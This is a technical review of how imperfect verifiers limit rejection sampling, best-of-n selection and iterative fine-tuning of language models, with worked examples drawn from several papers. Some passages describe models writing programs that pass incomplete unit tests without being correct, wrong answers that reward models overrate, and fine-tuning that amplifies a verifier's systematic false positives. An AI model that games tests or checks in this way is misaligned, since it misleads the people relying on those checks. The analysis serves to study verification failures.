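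An average error rate can hide a milder form of the same problem. Gupta and Joshi report that a verifier working without reference answers rejected 49.0% of the correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. So on the hardest problems, where correct responses are already rare, the verifier roughly doubles the number of samples needed to get a correct response that it accepts.

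### Weaker models and incomplete unit tests

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* tests whether a weak model can match a strong one by sampling programs until one passes the tests. Stroebl and colleagues used the original unit tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems, as the verifier. To decide which programs were really correct, they used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to the same problems. If some wrong programs pass even the extended tests, the true accuracy ceilings are lower than the reported ones.

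Stroebl and colleagues tested models from several families, including Llama 3.1, Code Llama, Cohere's Command models and GPT-4o, with at least 200 programs per problem on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. They left out problems where a program passed the extended tests but failed the original ones, so in this report's notation they set T to 1 and studied only false positives.

In a typical false positive, the problem asked for the positive numbers in a list, and the program also converted each number to an integer. It passed the original tests, which contained only integers, but failed the extended tests, which included decimals. Such gaps were common enough that on 70 of 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of 321 MBPP problems, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed the original tests were correct.

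Across the models, precision rose almost linearly with single-sample accuracy. If a strong model's accuracy on its first attempt exceeds a weak model's precision, the weak model cannot catch up, however many samples it draws. This was true of several models compared with GPT-4o. By the odds rule, a weak model can match a strong one on a single prompt only if T/F is larger than the strong model's odds of being correct divided by the weak model's. If the weak model's base rate is 0.2 and the strong model's is 0.9, T/F must be above 36.

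Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of accepted programs that are wrong, or 1 minus precision. By the odds rule, that share is higher for a weaker model even if F is the same for every model. A higher share therefore doesn't show that weak models' wrong programs are more likely to pass the tests, though Stroebl and colleagues come close to concluding this when they write that weaker models tend to produce fragile solutions that exploit the tests' limitations.

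Iyengar reanalysed the HumanEval data and computed F itself, the share of wrong programs that pass. F rose with model accuracy, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The rank correlation was 0.97 across 17 models, and 0.95 across 10 models on MBPP. Iyengar presents this as a replication of the earlier finding, although the two results measure different shares and show opposite trends. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but the tests catch a smaller fraction of them.

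Both can be true because the difference in how often the two models are correct outweighs the difference in F. Suppose the weaker model solves a problem 10% of the time, the stronger one solves it 90% of the time, and T is 1. The weaker model's accepted programs are then correct 88% of the time with F = 0.015, and the stronger model's are correct 97% of the time with F = 0.31. The ceiling on resampling therefore still holds, but mostly because weak models write more wrong programs to begin with.

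These results also mean that F depends on both the verifier and the model. Gupta and Joshi report a similar change for the verifier without reference answers. As the model producing the responses got stronger, the verifier's true negative rate fell from 0.68 to 0.17, so F rose from 0.32 to 0.83. A developer who replaces the model but keeps using the old error rates would overestimate the new precision.

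The evidence on ceilings comes from short coding problems with tests written by people. Stroebl and colleagues expect that tests written by a language model would add false negatives and might widen the gap between weak and strong models, but they did not try such tests.

### When a wrong answer is worse than none

So far a wrong answer and an empty result have counted as equally bad. In practice a program with a hidden bug can do more harm than no program. Let a correct answer bring a benefit B, a wrong one a cost C, and an empty result nothing. If P is the precision, returning an accepted answer is worth PB − (1 − P)C on average. This is positive when

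P/(1 − P) > C/B

Returning an accepted answer is worthwhile if the odds that it is correct exceed the ratio of the harm from a wrong answer to the benefit from a correct one. In the running example the odds are 2.25, so the harm must be less than 2.25 times the benefit. For the strict verifier the limit is 6.25. At p = 0.02, the lenient verifier's answers are worth returning only if the harm is less than a fifth of the benefit.

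For a single prompt with known p, T and F, this rule doesn't depend on n, because an answer accepted at the fiftieth attempt is as likely to be correct as one accepted at the first. Drawing more samples raises the chance of returning an answer, which always helps if the rule holds and always hurts otherwise.

Stroebl and colleagues nevertheless found that the best number of attempts is usually finite and small. They drew 200 programs per HumanEval problem and returned the first one that passed the original tests within K attempts. A correct program scored 1, a wrong one received a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8, depending on the setting, and returning no program scored 0. Sampling carried no penalty. They repeated this 1,000 times with the programs in a new order. With a penalty of 4, the best K was at most 5 for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared. With a high enough penalty,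 the best K was zero, which means the developer would do better not to use the model at all.

This is because a developer usually doesn't know p for each problem, and p varies widely. A model solves the easy problems in the first few attempts. Those that remain are mostly hard, and an accepted program is more likely to be wrong on a hard problem. The paper gives a simple model of this, with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B: 58% of problems are easy (p = 0.87), 42% are hard (p = 0.13), and the verifier has T = 1 and F = 0.25. These values give the following odds for a program that passes at each attempt.

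| Attempt | Share of remaining problems that are hard | Odds that an accepted program is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 83% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 97% | 0.72 |
| 4 | 99.5% | 0.62 |

Under the break-even rule, a developer should stop after three attempts if a wrong program costs 0.7 times the benefit of a correct one, after two if cost and benefit are equal, and after one if the cost is twice the benefit. If the cost is ten times the benefit, the developer should not make even one attempt. These results match the values Stroebl and colleagues calculated. Their model also implies that a developer should never stop if the cost is less than 0.6 times the benefit, because the odds on a hard problem are 0.60.

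How quickly the odds fall depends on the model. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of wrong programs among those returned rose steeply with K. For the Code Llama and Command models it rose slowly, and when mistakes did little harm the best K was much higher. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also did not estimate how much harm a bug does in any real application, so a particular developer can't use the experiment to decide when to stop. The harm may go beyond the bug itself, because programs that passed only the original tests also followed instructions about naming, comments and line length less often than correct programs did.

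### Verifier gain

The ceiling suggests a simple way to score a pairing of model and verifier. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, define verifier gain as precision minus the model's own accuracy, P − p. It is the improvement that rejection sampling approaches as the number of attempts grows. A little algebra connects it to Youden's index:

P − p = J × p(1 − p)/a

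In the running example, the gain is 0.8 × 0.16/0.26, or 49 percentage points. The gain has the same sign as J, so a misleading verifier makes the results worse. It also cannot exceed 1 − p, so a model that is nearly always right can gain little.

Lu and colleagues measured these quantities for 37 models on nine benchmarks, including Sudoku, school mathematics and factual recall. A model gained least when it verified its own answers and most when a model from a different family verified them. Verifiers accepted more mistakes from models whose solutions resembled their own. Gains were larger on mathematical and logical tasks than on factual ones, where checking an answer requires mostly the same knowledge as finding it.

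Strong reasoning models such as Qwen3 gained almost nothing from checking themselves. Lu and colleagues suspect that these models already check their work while solving the problem. Phrases like "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions but in only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Arithmetic may also explain part of the difference between checking itself and checking other families. A strong model that checks itself starts with a high p and has little room to improve, whereas the models it checks in other families are often weaker and have more room. A smaller gain from self-checking is therefore not enough to show a bias toward familiar answers. The rise in false positives is better evidence of that bias, because F does not depend on p in the same mechanical way.

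To test whether verifier gain predicts real results, Lu and colleagues ran rejection sampling with 12 of the smaller models, pairing each one as solver with all 12 as verifiers. For each problem, the solver wrote solutions until the verifier accepted one, up to a limit of three or ten attempts. If the verifier accepted none, they kept the last solution. Across the 144 pairs, the measured improvement correlated with verifier gain, and the correlation was considerably stronger with the limit of ten than with the limit of three.

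The formulas above explain why. Because the last solution counts whatever the verdict, only the first n − 1 attempts are filtered. The result has accuracy P if the verifier accepts one of those, and accuracy p otherwise. The improvement after n attempts is therefore

(P − p) × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹)

When the verifier accepts 26% of responses (a = 0.26), three attempts achieve 45% of the verifier gain and ten achieve 93%. A verifier that accepts fewer responses needs more attempts to achieve the same share of its gain. The strict verifier has a gain of 66 points and the lenient one 49, but after ten attempts the lenient one has produced an improvement of 46 points and the strict one 44. A developer who compares verifiers only by their gain can therefore choose a strict one when a lenient one would work better within the budget.

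The correlation is also weak evidence that the predicted gains are the right size. Lu and colleagues calculate precision over all accepted responses in a dataset, most of which come from easy problems. Rejection sampling returns one answer per problem, so hard problems count as much as easy ones. Suppose the lenient verifier is used on two problems, with p = 0.8 and p = 0.02. Its precision is 97% on the first and 16% on the second, so unlimited sampling gives an average accuracy of 56%. The pooled precision is 86%. The model's own accuracy is 41%, so the predicted gain is 45 points and the real one is 15. Pooling errs by overestimating the gain whenever T and F are the same for all problems and J is positive. Lu and colleagues recommend verifier gain partly because it can be estimated from a single round of verification, but correcting this error requires several responses to each problem.

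## Graded scores and the choice of threshold

Many verifiers return a score instead of a verdict. A language model acting as judge may grade a response from 0 to 10, and a reward model, a network trained to rate responses, returns a real number. The developer turns the score into a verdict by accepting every response that scores at or above some threshold. A higher threshold accepts fewer correct responses and fewer incorrect ones, so T and F both depend on the threshold. The lenient verifier (T = 0.9, F = 0.1) and the strict one (T = 0.5, F = 0.02) from the earlier sections could be the same program with different thresholds.

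### The ROC curve

The ROC curve plots these pairs, with F on the horizontal axis and T on the vertical axis. It starts at the origin, where the threshold is so high that no response passes, and ends at the top right corner, where every response passes. A score unrelated to correctness gives the diagonal, T = F.

On this plot, J is the height of a point above the diagonal, and T/F is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the point. J and T/F usually peak at different thresholds. The lenient point has the higher J, but the strict point has the higher T/F and therefore the higher precision.

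The slope of the curve explains why. If the developer lowers the threshold slightly, T and F both rise, and the ratio of T's increase to F's is the likelihood ratio of the newly accepted responses alone. J keeps rising as long as this ratio is above 1. At the threshold with the largest J, the ratio has fallen to 1, so the last responses accepted are no more likely to be correct than an unfiltered response. Maximising J therefore means accepting every response that is more likely to be correct than the model's average response, and those that are only slightly more likely lower the precision of the whole set.

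A curve is concave if its slope never increases from left to right. On a concave curve, a response with a higher score is at least as likely to be correct as one with a lower score, so the strictest threshold gives the highest precision, although it may also require the most samples.

### What a stricter threshold costs

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how the shape of this curve determines the results of rejection sampling and best-of-n on a single prompt. For rejection sampling, the paper takes the formulas for a fixed verdict, where the average number of samples is 1/a and accuracy is Tp/a, and lets T vary with F along the curve.

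Suppose a verifier grades responses as high, medium or low, and p is 0.2.

| Score | Share of correct responses | Share of incorrect responses | Chance that a response with this score is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 2% | 83% |
| Medium | 40% | 18% | 36% |
| Low | 20% | 80% | 6% |

If the developer accepts high and medium scores, T is 0.8, F is 0.2 and J is 0.6. Rejection sampling then takes 3.1 samples on average and is right 50% of the time. If the developer accepts only high scores, J falls to 0.38 but accuracy rises to 83%, and rejection sampling takes 10.4 samples on average.

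The stricter threshold raises accuracy by 33 percentage points but requires 7.3 more samples. If wrong answers do no harm, the stricter threshold is worth using when a sample costs less than 4.6% of the value of a correct answer, and if a sample costs more than 14%, the developer should take the first response without filtering. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the limit for using the stricter threshold doubles to about 9%. Youden's index is not enough to choose the threshold because it leaves out both the cost of sampling and the harm from errors.

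The developer can also choose a point between two thresholds, for instance by accepting every sample with a high score and a random half of those with medium scores. On the ROC curve, such mixtures lie on the straight line between the two thresholds' points.

### The slope at the origin sets the ceiling

A two-level verifier could merge the three-level verifier's high and medium grades into a single passing grade. Its curve would run straight from the origin to the point F = 0.2, T = 0.8, and then straight to the top right corner. A developer who wanted to be stricter could only reject some of the passing responses at random, which requires more samples and leaves precision at 50%.

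Dorner and colleagues prove a general version of this. As the average number of samples grows, the accuracy of rejection sampling approaches

p·T′(0) / (p·T′(0) + 1 − p)

where T′(0) is the slope of the ROC curve at the origin. This is the odds rule with that slope in place of T/F. The three-level verifier has a slope of 20 at the origin and the two-level verifier has a slope of 4. At p = 0.2 the prior odds are 0.25, so the odds among accepted responses are 5 and 1, which gives ceilings of 83% and 50%.

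The result assumes that the curve starts at T = 0 and is smooth near the origin. If there is a threshold that some correct responses pass and no incorrect ones do, the curve starts above T = 0, and accuracy reaches 100% with a finite amount of sampling.

Summarizing the whole curve in one number can hide the difference between the two verifiers. Both have a maximum J of 0.6, and their areas under the curve, a common measure of a score's quality, are 0.83 and 0.80. This area is the probability that a random correct response scores higher than a random incorrect one, counting ties as half, and most of these comparisons involve an incorrect response with a low score.

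### Best-of-n as a moving threshold

Best-of-n has no explicit threshold, but increasing n has much the same effect as raising one. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, describe each response by its quantile, the share of the model's responses that score no higher. The quantiles of random responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n responses has a quantile below u only if all n do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Its average quantile is n/(n + 1), so the best of 8 responses scores higher, on average, than 89% of the model's responses, and the best of 64 scores higher than 98%.

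When the highest-scoring of n samples is kept, a larger n moves the selection toward the left end of the ROC curve, where a graded score may separate correct and incorrect responses better. With a pass/fail verdict, a larger n can't make the selection stricter because all accepted responses tie. This is why Stroebl and colleagues found a limit on accuracy that more samples could not raise.

Dorner and colleagues show that best-of-n approaches the same limit as rejection sampling, but more slowly. For a score with ROC curve T(F), they derive

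accuracy = 1 − (1 − p)·n·∫ (1 − a(F))ⁿ⁻¹ dF

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and a(F) = p·T(F) + (1 − p)·F is the acceptance rate at each point of the curve. Unlike rejection sampling, which depends on one point, best-of-n depends on the whole curve. For the two example verifiers at p = 0.2, the formulas give the following accuracies.

| Samples (average for rejection sampling, n for best-of-n) | Rejection sampling, three levels | Rejection sampling, two levels | Best-of-n, three levels | Best-of-n, two levels |
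|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 34% | 34% | 31% | 30% |
| 3 | 48% | 48% | 39% | 36% |
| 4 | 54% | 50% | 45% | 41% |
| 8 | 72% | 50% | 61% | 48% |
| 16 | 83% | 50% | 74% | 50% |
| 32 | 83% | 50% | 81% | 50% |
| No limit | 83% | 50% | 83% | 50% |

Rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-n in every row, and Dorner and colleagues prove that this holds for any concave curve. Their proof can be read as comparing a fixed threshold with one that varies. A response wins best-of-n if it beats the other n − 1, so the highest score among those others acts as its threshold. On average this threshold rejects (n − 1)/n of the model's responses, the same share as a fixed threshold that accepts one response in n. But it varies from batch to batch, so best-of-n accepts a poor response when the whole batch is weak and discards good responses when a batch contains several.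 When the ROC curve is concave, F is a convex function of the share rejected. The average of a convex function is at least as large as its value at the average (Jensen's inequality), so the varying threshold lets through at least as many incorrect responses as the fixed one.

Even with a perfect verifier, rejection sampling is more accurate than best-of-n for the same average number of samples. At p = 0.2, the best of two responses is correct 36% of the time. Rejection sampling is correct 40% of the time if it accepts every correct response and just enough incorrect ones, chosen at random, to average two samples.

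Best-of-n still has practical advantages. The developer chooses exactly how many responses to generate and can generate them all in parallel. Rejection sampling is harder to run in parallel, and the number of samples it needs depends indirectly on the threshold and varies between runs. When the average is 10.4 samples, about 5% of runs need more than 30.

### Why small runs do not predict large ones

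In the table, rejection sampling performs identically with both verifiers at one, two and three samples. A developer who stopped there could not tell which verifier ends at 50% and which at 83%. Up to an average of 3.1 samples, rejection sampling doesn't have to distinguish high scores from medium ones, so its results don't depend on the part of the curve that sets the ceiling.

Dorner and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Suppose a developer knows the accuracy of rejection sampling for every average amount of compute up to some budget. There is always one score that fits all these observations and eventually gives 100% accuracy, and another that fits them but eventually gives zero. If the score's ROC curve is concave, accuracy can't fall. But if accuracy is still rising at the end of the budget, it may stop improving there or go on to reach 100%.

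Best-of-n uses the whole curve at every n, so in principle even results at small n contain some information about its left end. The two verifiers in the table already differ by one percentage point at n = 2. But the effect can be too small to measure. Altering only the leftmost 0.1% of the curve changes best-of-10 accuracy by at most 0.8 points at p = 0.2, yet this part alone can determine the limit. A more direct way to estimate the limit would be to collect the highest-scoring responses from a large sample and check their correctness by other means.

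### Experiments on GSM8K and MATH500

Dorner and colleagues tested the theory with Qwen3 and Llama models on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, and on MATH500. The verifier reasoned about each answer and graded it from 0 to 10. It usually did this five times, and the score was the average grade.

For each of a few questions, they generated and scored 1,000 responses, estimated the ROC curve, and compared the predicted accuracies with simulated runs of both methods. The predictions closely matched the simulations. On one GSM8K question answered by Qwen3-1.7B, best-of-n had nearly the same accuracy with every verifier up to n = 3, but at larger n its accuracy differed between verifiers. On another question, rejection sampling beat best-of-n with both verifiers, although one of the ROC curves was not entirely concave.

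The close match mainly confirms that the formulas are right, because the simulations drew from the same 1,000 responses that Dorner and colleagues had used to estimate the curves. It doesn't show how well a curve estimated on one set of responses predicts the results on new ones, which a developer would need to know.

The theory covers one prompt at a time, but the experiments used full test sets. Qwen3-1.7B generated the answers, and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B verified them. Rejection sampling stopped after at most 25 attempts, and a question without an accepted answer counted as wrong. On both datasets, rejection sampling was more accurate than best-of-n at the same average number of samples, but the gap closed as that number grew. On GSM8K, the two verifiers gave the same accuracy when the average number of samples was low, but their accuracies differed noticeably when it was higher.

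Part of rejection sampling's advantage over best-of-n on whole datasets may have a different cause from the one in the proof. With one threshold for all questions, rejection sampling draws more samples on questions where few responses pass, while best-of-n draws the same number for every question. If those questions also benefit most from further attempts, this would help rejection sampling even without Jensen's inequality.

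### How far selection moves the model's output

Selection changes the distribution of the responses that a user sees. The usual measure of this change is the relative entropy, or KL divergence, between the selected responses and the model's own. A small divergence suggests that selection has largely preserved the model's other abilities, including those that the score does not measure. For best-of-n, many papers gave the divergence as

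log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms. The formula follows from the quantiles. The winner's quantile u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, compared with a density of 1 for an ordinary response. The average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over winners is log n plus n − 1 times the average of log u, which is −1/n.

Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula log n − (n − 1)/n is an upper bound on the KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the original model, and that the true divergence can be much smaller. In their example, a model has only two possible outputs, which are equally likely, and one scores higher. Best-of-n can at most make the better output certain, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. At n = 8, the formula gives 1.20 and the true value is 0.67. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same response twice in n samples.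 If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ.

The same reasoning applies to a verifier that only accepts or rejects. Selecting among accepted responses makes each at most 1/a times as probable as before, so the divergence can't exceed log(1/a). For the lenient verifier at p = 0.2, where a is 0.26, that limit is 1.35 for any n.

Rejection sampling with a threshold that accepts one response in n has a divergence from the original model of exactly log n, because each accepted response becomes n times as probable. For n = 8 this is 2.08, compared with at most 1.20 for best-of-8. Rejection sampling is more accurate for the same number of sampled responses, but it departs further from the original model.

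In *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) study what an imperfect verifier can achieve when this departure is limited. They use a different measure, called coverage. Selection multiplies the probability of each response by some factor, and the average of this factor over the selected responses must not exceed a limit β. Ordinary rejection sampling has a factor of 1/a, so it exceeds the limit when β is below 1/a. They propose variants that stay within the limit by sometimes returning a response the verifier rejected.

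With a perfect verifier, the best accuracy within the limit is p + √(p(1 − p)(β − 1)), which reaches 100% at β = 1/p. An imperfect verifier falls short of this by an amount that depends on β in three stages:

- While β is below both 1/p and 1/a, the shortfall grows roughly with the square root of β.
- Between 1/p and 1/a, the outcome depends on the acceptance rate. A verifier with positive J that accepts fewer responses than are correct (a < p) catches up. One that accepts more (a > p) has already reached its own ceiling, so it falls further behind.
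- Above both values, the shortfall stays constant at 1 minus the precision.

Mukherjee and colleagues state their results in terms of J, but for small β, J appears in their formula only as part of the verdict correlation φ. An imperfect verifier thus gives a fraction φ of the improvement that a perfect one would give under the same limit.

Limiting how far the model can move from the original can reverse the ranking of two thresholds. At p = 0.2 and β = 2, a perfect verifier raises accuracy from 20% to 60%. The lenient verifier has φ = 0.73 and reaches 49%, while the strict one has φ = 0.60 and reaches 44%. Without the limit, the lenient verifier reaches 69% and the strict one 86%. A developer who must stay close to the original model should therefore choose the threshold with the highest φ, and one who can move far from it should choose the threshold with the highest T/F.

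In experiments with Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-14B, the measured shortfalls followed the predicted three stages. To use the proposed methods, a developer would have to estimate the verifier's acceptance rate for each prompt. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend their variants of rejection sampling when β is small and best-of-n when it is large. A developer who cares only about correctness has little reason to set a small β, but one who also values qualities the verifier ignores might have reason to.

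### When wrong answers get the highest scores

Dorner and colleagues prove that the accuracy of best-of-n never falls as n grows if the ROC curve is concave. If the curve is not concave, accuracy can fall to zero. Suppose that 1% of the incorrect responses in the three-level example contain something that raises their score from low to above all others. The maximum J barely changes, from 0.60 to 0.59. But the accuracy of best-of-n peaks at 66% with 20 samples, falls to 37% with 100, and is below 2% with 500, because a large batch almost always contains one of the overrated responses. If the developer keeps the threshold at "high", rejection sampling accepts the overrated responses along with the other high-scoring ones, and its accuracy is 77%.

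Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study when this kind of decline occurs. Among n responses, about np are correct and n(1 − p) are incorrect, and best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring correct response outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one. For large n, these two maximum scores depend on the upper tails of the score distributions. The change in accuracy from n = 1 to n = 2 depends instead on whether a random correct response outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. As n grows, accuracy can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

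If both score distributions are normal, the one with the larger standard deviation wins in the long run, whatever the means. Accuracy then rises at first and later falls if correct responses have the higher mean (μ_c > μ_w) but incorrect ones have the larger spread (σ_w > σ_c). The two maxima draw level at roughly

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

This number is extremely sensitive to the standard deviations. If the means differ by 1.5 and the standard deviations are 1 for correct responses and 1.5 for incorrect ones, n* is about 90. If the standard deviation for incorrect responses is 1.25 instead, n* is about 66 million, so no developer would see the decline.

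When correct and incorrect responses have different normal score distributions, accuracy approaches either 0% or 100% as the threshold rises. This happens because the slope of the ROC curve at the origin is either zero or infinite. Ceilings in between, such as 83%, can arise when responses tie at the highest score. A judge that grades from 0 to 10 can give a 10 to both correct and incorrect responses, which makes the slope positive and finite. Dorner and colleagues encountered such ties in their experiments, where rejection sampling often stopped after a few samples even at the maximum threshold. Yano and colleagues assume continuous scores, which suits reward models better than judges with a few grades.

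Yano and colleagues find that when scores are normally distributed, the failure rate falls only as a power of the number of samples n, even if correct responses have the stronger tail. With a perfect verifier, the failure rate falls exponentially, as (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability that a single sample is correct.

The theory was compared with data from 2,878 problem-model pairs, with 10,000 responses each, scored by six reward models. Correct responses had higher average scores, but incorrect ones often had higher variance, and in some settings accuracy did fall as n grew. The variances are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it, because variance determines the far tail only if the distribution is close to normal. The clearest confirmation of the four patterns and of n* came from synthetic data with normal scores, which satisfy the theory's assumptions by design.

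Yano and colleagues also turned n* into a stopping rule that needs no correctness labels. After at least 32 samples, the rule fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores and treats the one with the higher mean as the correct responses. It stops sampling if the other distribution is wider and the number of samples has passed the estimated n*. They report results for RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, a reward model that produced especially frequent declines in accuracy. The rule raised accuracy and saved samples on the problems where accuracy declined, but did not improve accuracy where it rose steadily. Because the rule relies on correct responses having the higher average score, it would fail on a prompt where the reward model scores wrong answers higher on average.

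## Fine-tuning on accepted samples, once and repeatedly

Selection leaves the model unchanged, so a developer has to generate extra samples for every new prompt. Fine-tuning on the accepted responses trains the model to produce responses like them directly. The developer can then filter the new model's responses and fine-tune again.

STaR, a method from 2022, is an early example. In each round, the model writes one response per problem, and the developer retrains the original model on the responses that reach the correct answer. For difficult problems, STaR puts the answer in the prompt so that the model can write reasoning that leads to it. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, contrast this with RAFT, a method from 2023 that samples several responses per prompt and continues training the current model. *BRiTE* (2025) relates such methods to expectation-maximisation,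 a statistical procedure for data with a hidden part, which here is the reasoning behind a correct answer. One step finds such reasoning by rejection sampling, and the next trains the model to make it more likely.

### Two idealised cases

Suppose fine-tuning works perfectly, so that the new model generates each response as often as it appears among the accepted samples. The new model's accuracy then equals the filter's precision. In the running example (p = 0.2, T = 0.9, F = 0.1), accuracy rises from 20% to 69%.

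If the verifier's errors are random, T and F stay the same for the new model. By the odds rule, every round multiplies the odds of a correct response by T/F, which is 9 here:

odds after k rounds = (T/F)ᵏ × p/(1 − p)

Accuracy is 69% after one round, 95% after two and 99% after three.

If the verifier is deterministic and its errors are systematic, the second round changes nothing. The new model writes only responses that the verifier has already accepted, so the verifier accepts them all again. On these responses, T and F are both 1, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and accuracy stays at 69%.

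Stroebl and colleagues infer from the ceiling on resampling that training on filtered data will probably bring limited gains unless the base model is better or the verifier is highly accurate. This holds when the verifier's errors are deterministic, but not when they are random. The 69% ceiling applies to responses that have passed one check. After k rounds with random errors, the model generates responses as if each had passed k independent checks. A developer could reach the same 99% without training by keeping only responses that pass three separate checks, which takes about 6.8 samples per response kept. The extra accuracy comes from new verdicts, which a deterministic verifier can't provide because it always gives the same verdict on the same response.

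When the verifier's errors are random, the acceptance rate rises from 26% to 65%, then 86%, and levels off at 90% because the verifier still rejects a tenth of the correct responses. With a deterministic verifier, it jumps to 100% after one round, although 31% of the responses are wrong. An acceptance rate near 100% is therefore poor evidence that the model has learned the task.

### Why real fine-tuning lies between the two cases

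A real model is trained on only a small sample of accepted responses and learns some of the features they share. Whether it learns to repeat a systematic false positive depends on whether it can learn the property that triggers the verifier's mistake. If that property is too obscure to learn, the new model's wrong responses will have it about as often as before. F then stays near 0.1, and the errors act like random ones even though the verifier is deterministic.

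Many verifiers probably make both kinds of error. For example, a verifier might always accept the 5% of wrong responses that have a certain property, and accept other wrong responses at random often enough to bring F to 0.1. It accepts correct responses at random with probability 0.9, as before. The table compares this mixture with the two pure cases, again assuming that fine-tuning reproduces the accepted distribution.

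| Rounds of training | Random errors | Systematic errors | Mixed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| 2 | 95% | 69% | 79% |
| 3 | 99% | 69% | 78% |
| 10 | 100% | 69% | 64% |
| 20 | 100% | 69% | 38% |

With mixed errors, accuracy first rises because the random false positives disappear. It later falls because the verifier always accepts wrong responses with the special property but accepts correct responses only 90% of the time. Each round therefore shifts some probability from correct responses to these wrong ones. The acceptance rate keeps rising while accuracy falls, and reaches 96% after 20 rounds. If the verifier accepted every correct response, accuracy would level off at 83%.

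Real models also differ from the idealised one because they apply what they learn from one prompt to others. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. Its predictions were within 1% of the true values for 20.2% of matrices. The researchers then collected its most likely prediction for each of millions of new matrices, kept the predictions within 1%, and trained a new transformer on them from scratch.

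Because there was only one prediction per matrix, filtering could only select problems that the first transformer had already solved, not the better of several answers to the same problem. In the idealised case, training on this selection would change nothing, yet accuracy nearly doubled, so the new transformer must have generalised from solved problems to unsolved ones. It was still far less accurate than its training data, all of which was within the 1% tolerance. The precision of filtered data is therefore not a reliable lower or upper bound on the accuracy of a model trained on it.

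### How much of the change concerns correctness

With a deterministic verifier, perfect fine-tuning gives the model the same output distribution as rejection sampling from the old model. The KL divergence of this distribution from the old model's is −log₂(a), where a is the acceptance rate. For a = 0.26, it is 1.94 bits.

The chain rule for KL divergence splits this total into a part that concerns correctness and a part that concerns the choice of response within each class:

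total = KL of correctness + P × KL among correct responses + (1 − P) × KL among incorrect responses

P is the share of the new model's responses that are correct, here 69%. The first term measures the change from 20% to 69% correct, which is 0.82 bits, the same as the information in a single acceptance calculated earlier. Among correct responses, the new model writes only the 90% that the verifier accepts, a change of log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits. Among incorrect responses, it writes only the 10% that pass, a change of log₂(1/0.1), or 3.32 bits. Weighted by the shares of correct and incorrect responses, 69% and 31%, these come to 0.11 and 1.02 bits, or 1.13 bits together.

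More than half of the change thus comes from the model replacing mistakes that the verifier catches with mistakes that it misses, which does not improve accuracy.

With random errors, a response's chance of acceptance depends only on whether it is correct, so the mix of responses stays the same among correct responses and among incorrect ones. The divergence is only the 0.82 bits from the change in the share of correct responses. Two rounds with random errors move the model 1.95 bits from the original and bring it to 95% accuracy. One round with a deterministic verifier moves it almost exactly as far but brings it to only 69%.

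If the strict verifier from the earlier sections (T = 0.5, F = 0.02) is deterministic, one round moves the model 3.11 bits. Of these, 1.47 bits concern correctness, 0.78 come from changes among the incorrect responses, and 0.86 come from changes among the correct ones. The lenient verifier's figure for changes among the correct responses is only 0.11 bits. The strict verifier produces purer data, but the model also stops writing half of the correct responses it used to write.

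### Purity against quantity and variety

A strict filter can also shift training toward easy prompts. With equal numbers of easy prompts (p = 0.8) and hard prompts (p = 0.02), all sampled equally often, the lenient verifier accepts about 6 responses to easy prompts for every response it accepts to a hard one. The strict verifier accepts about 14. A perfect verifier would accept 40, so some of this imbalance comes from accepting fewer wrong responses. The lenient verifier keeps more responses to hard prompts mainly because it accepts wrong ones. A developer can correct the imbalance by sampling hard prompts more often, which takes more compute.

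Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues at Cohere studied this trade-off with programs in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025). A strong model, usually DeepSeek-V3, wrote both the solutions and the unit tests, and the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on solutions that passed. In the comparisons of strictness, every training set contained 70,000 of these solutions plus the same amount of public code, so a strict filter could do worse only by changing which examples were in the set.

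Requiring a solution to pass two tests instead of one raised the average score on coding benchmarks by 3 percentage points, but requiring more than two lowered it again. The stricter filters had removed a disproportionate share of the hard problems, which Gureja and colleagues attribute partly to weaknesses in the generated tests. For example, if each test wrongly fails 5% of correct solutions to easy problems and 30% of correct solutions to hard ones, and the tests err independently, four tests pass 81% of the correct easy solutions but only 24% of the correct hard ones.

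In a separate experiment, Gureja and colleagues varied the difficulty of the problems directly and accepted solutions that passed at least 60% of their tests. A model trained on 40% hard and 20% easy problems scored 6 points higher than one trained on 20% hard and 40% easy problems. They also trained two models on solutions to the same 41,000 problems. The model trained on solutions that passed 85% of their tests on average scored 3 points higher than the one trained on solutions that passed 5%. In these experiments, the choice of problems affected scores at least as much as the correctness of the solutions.

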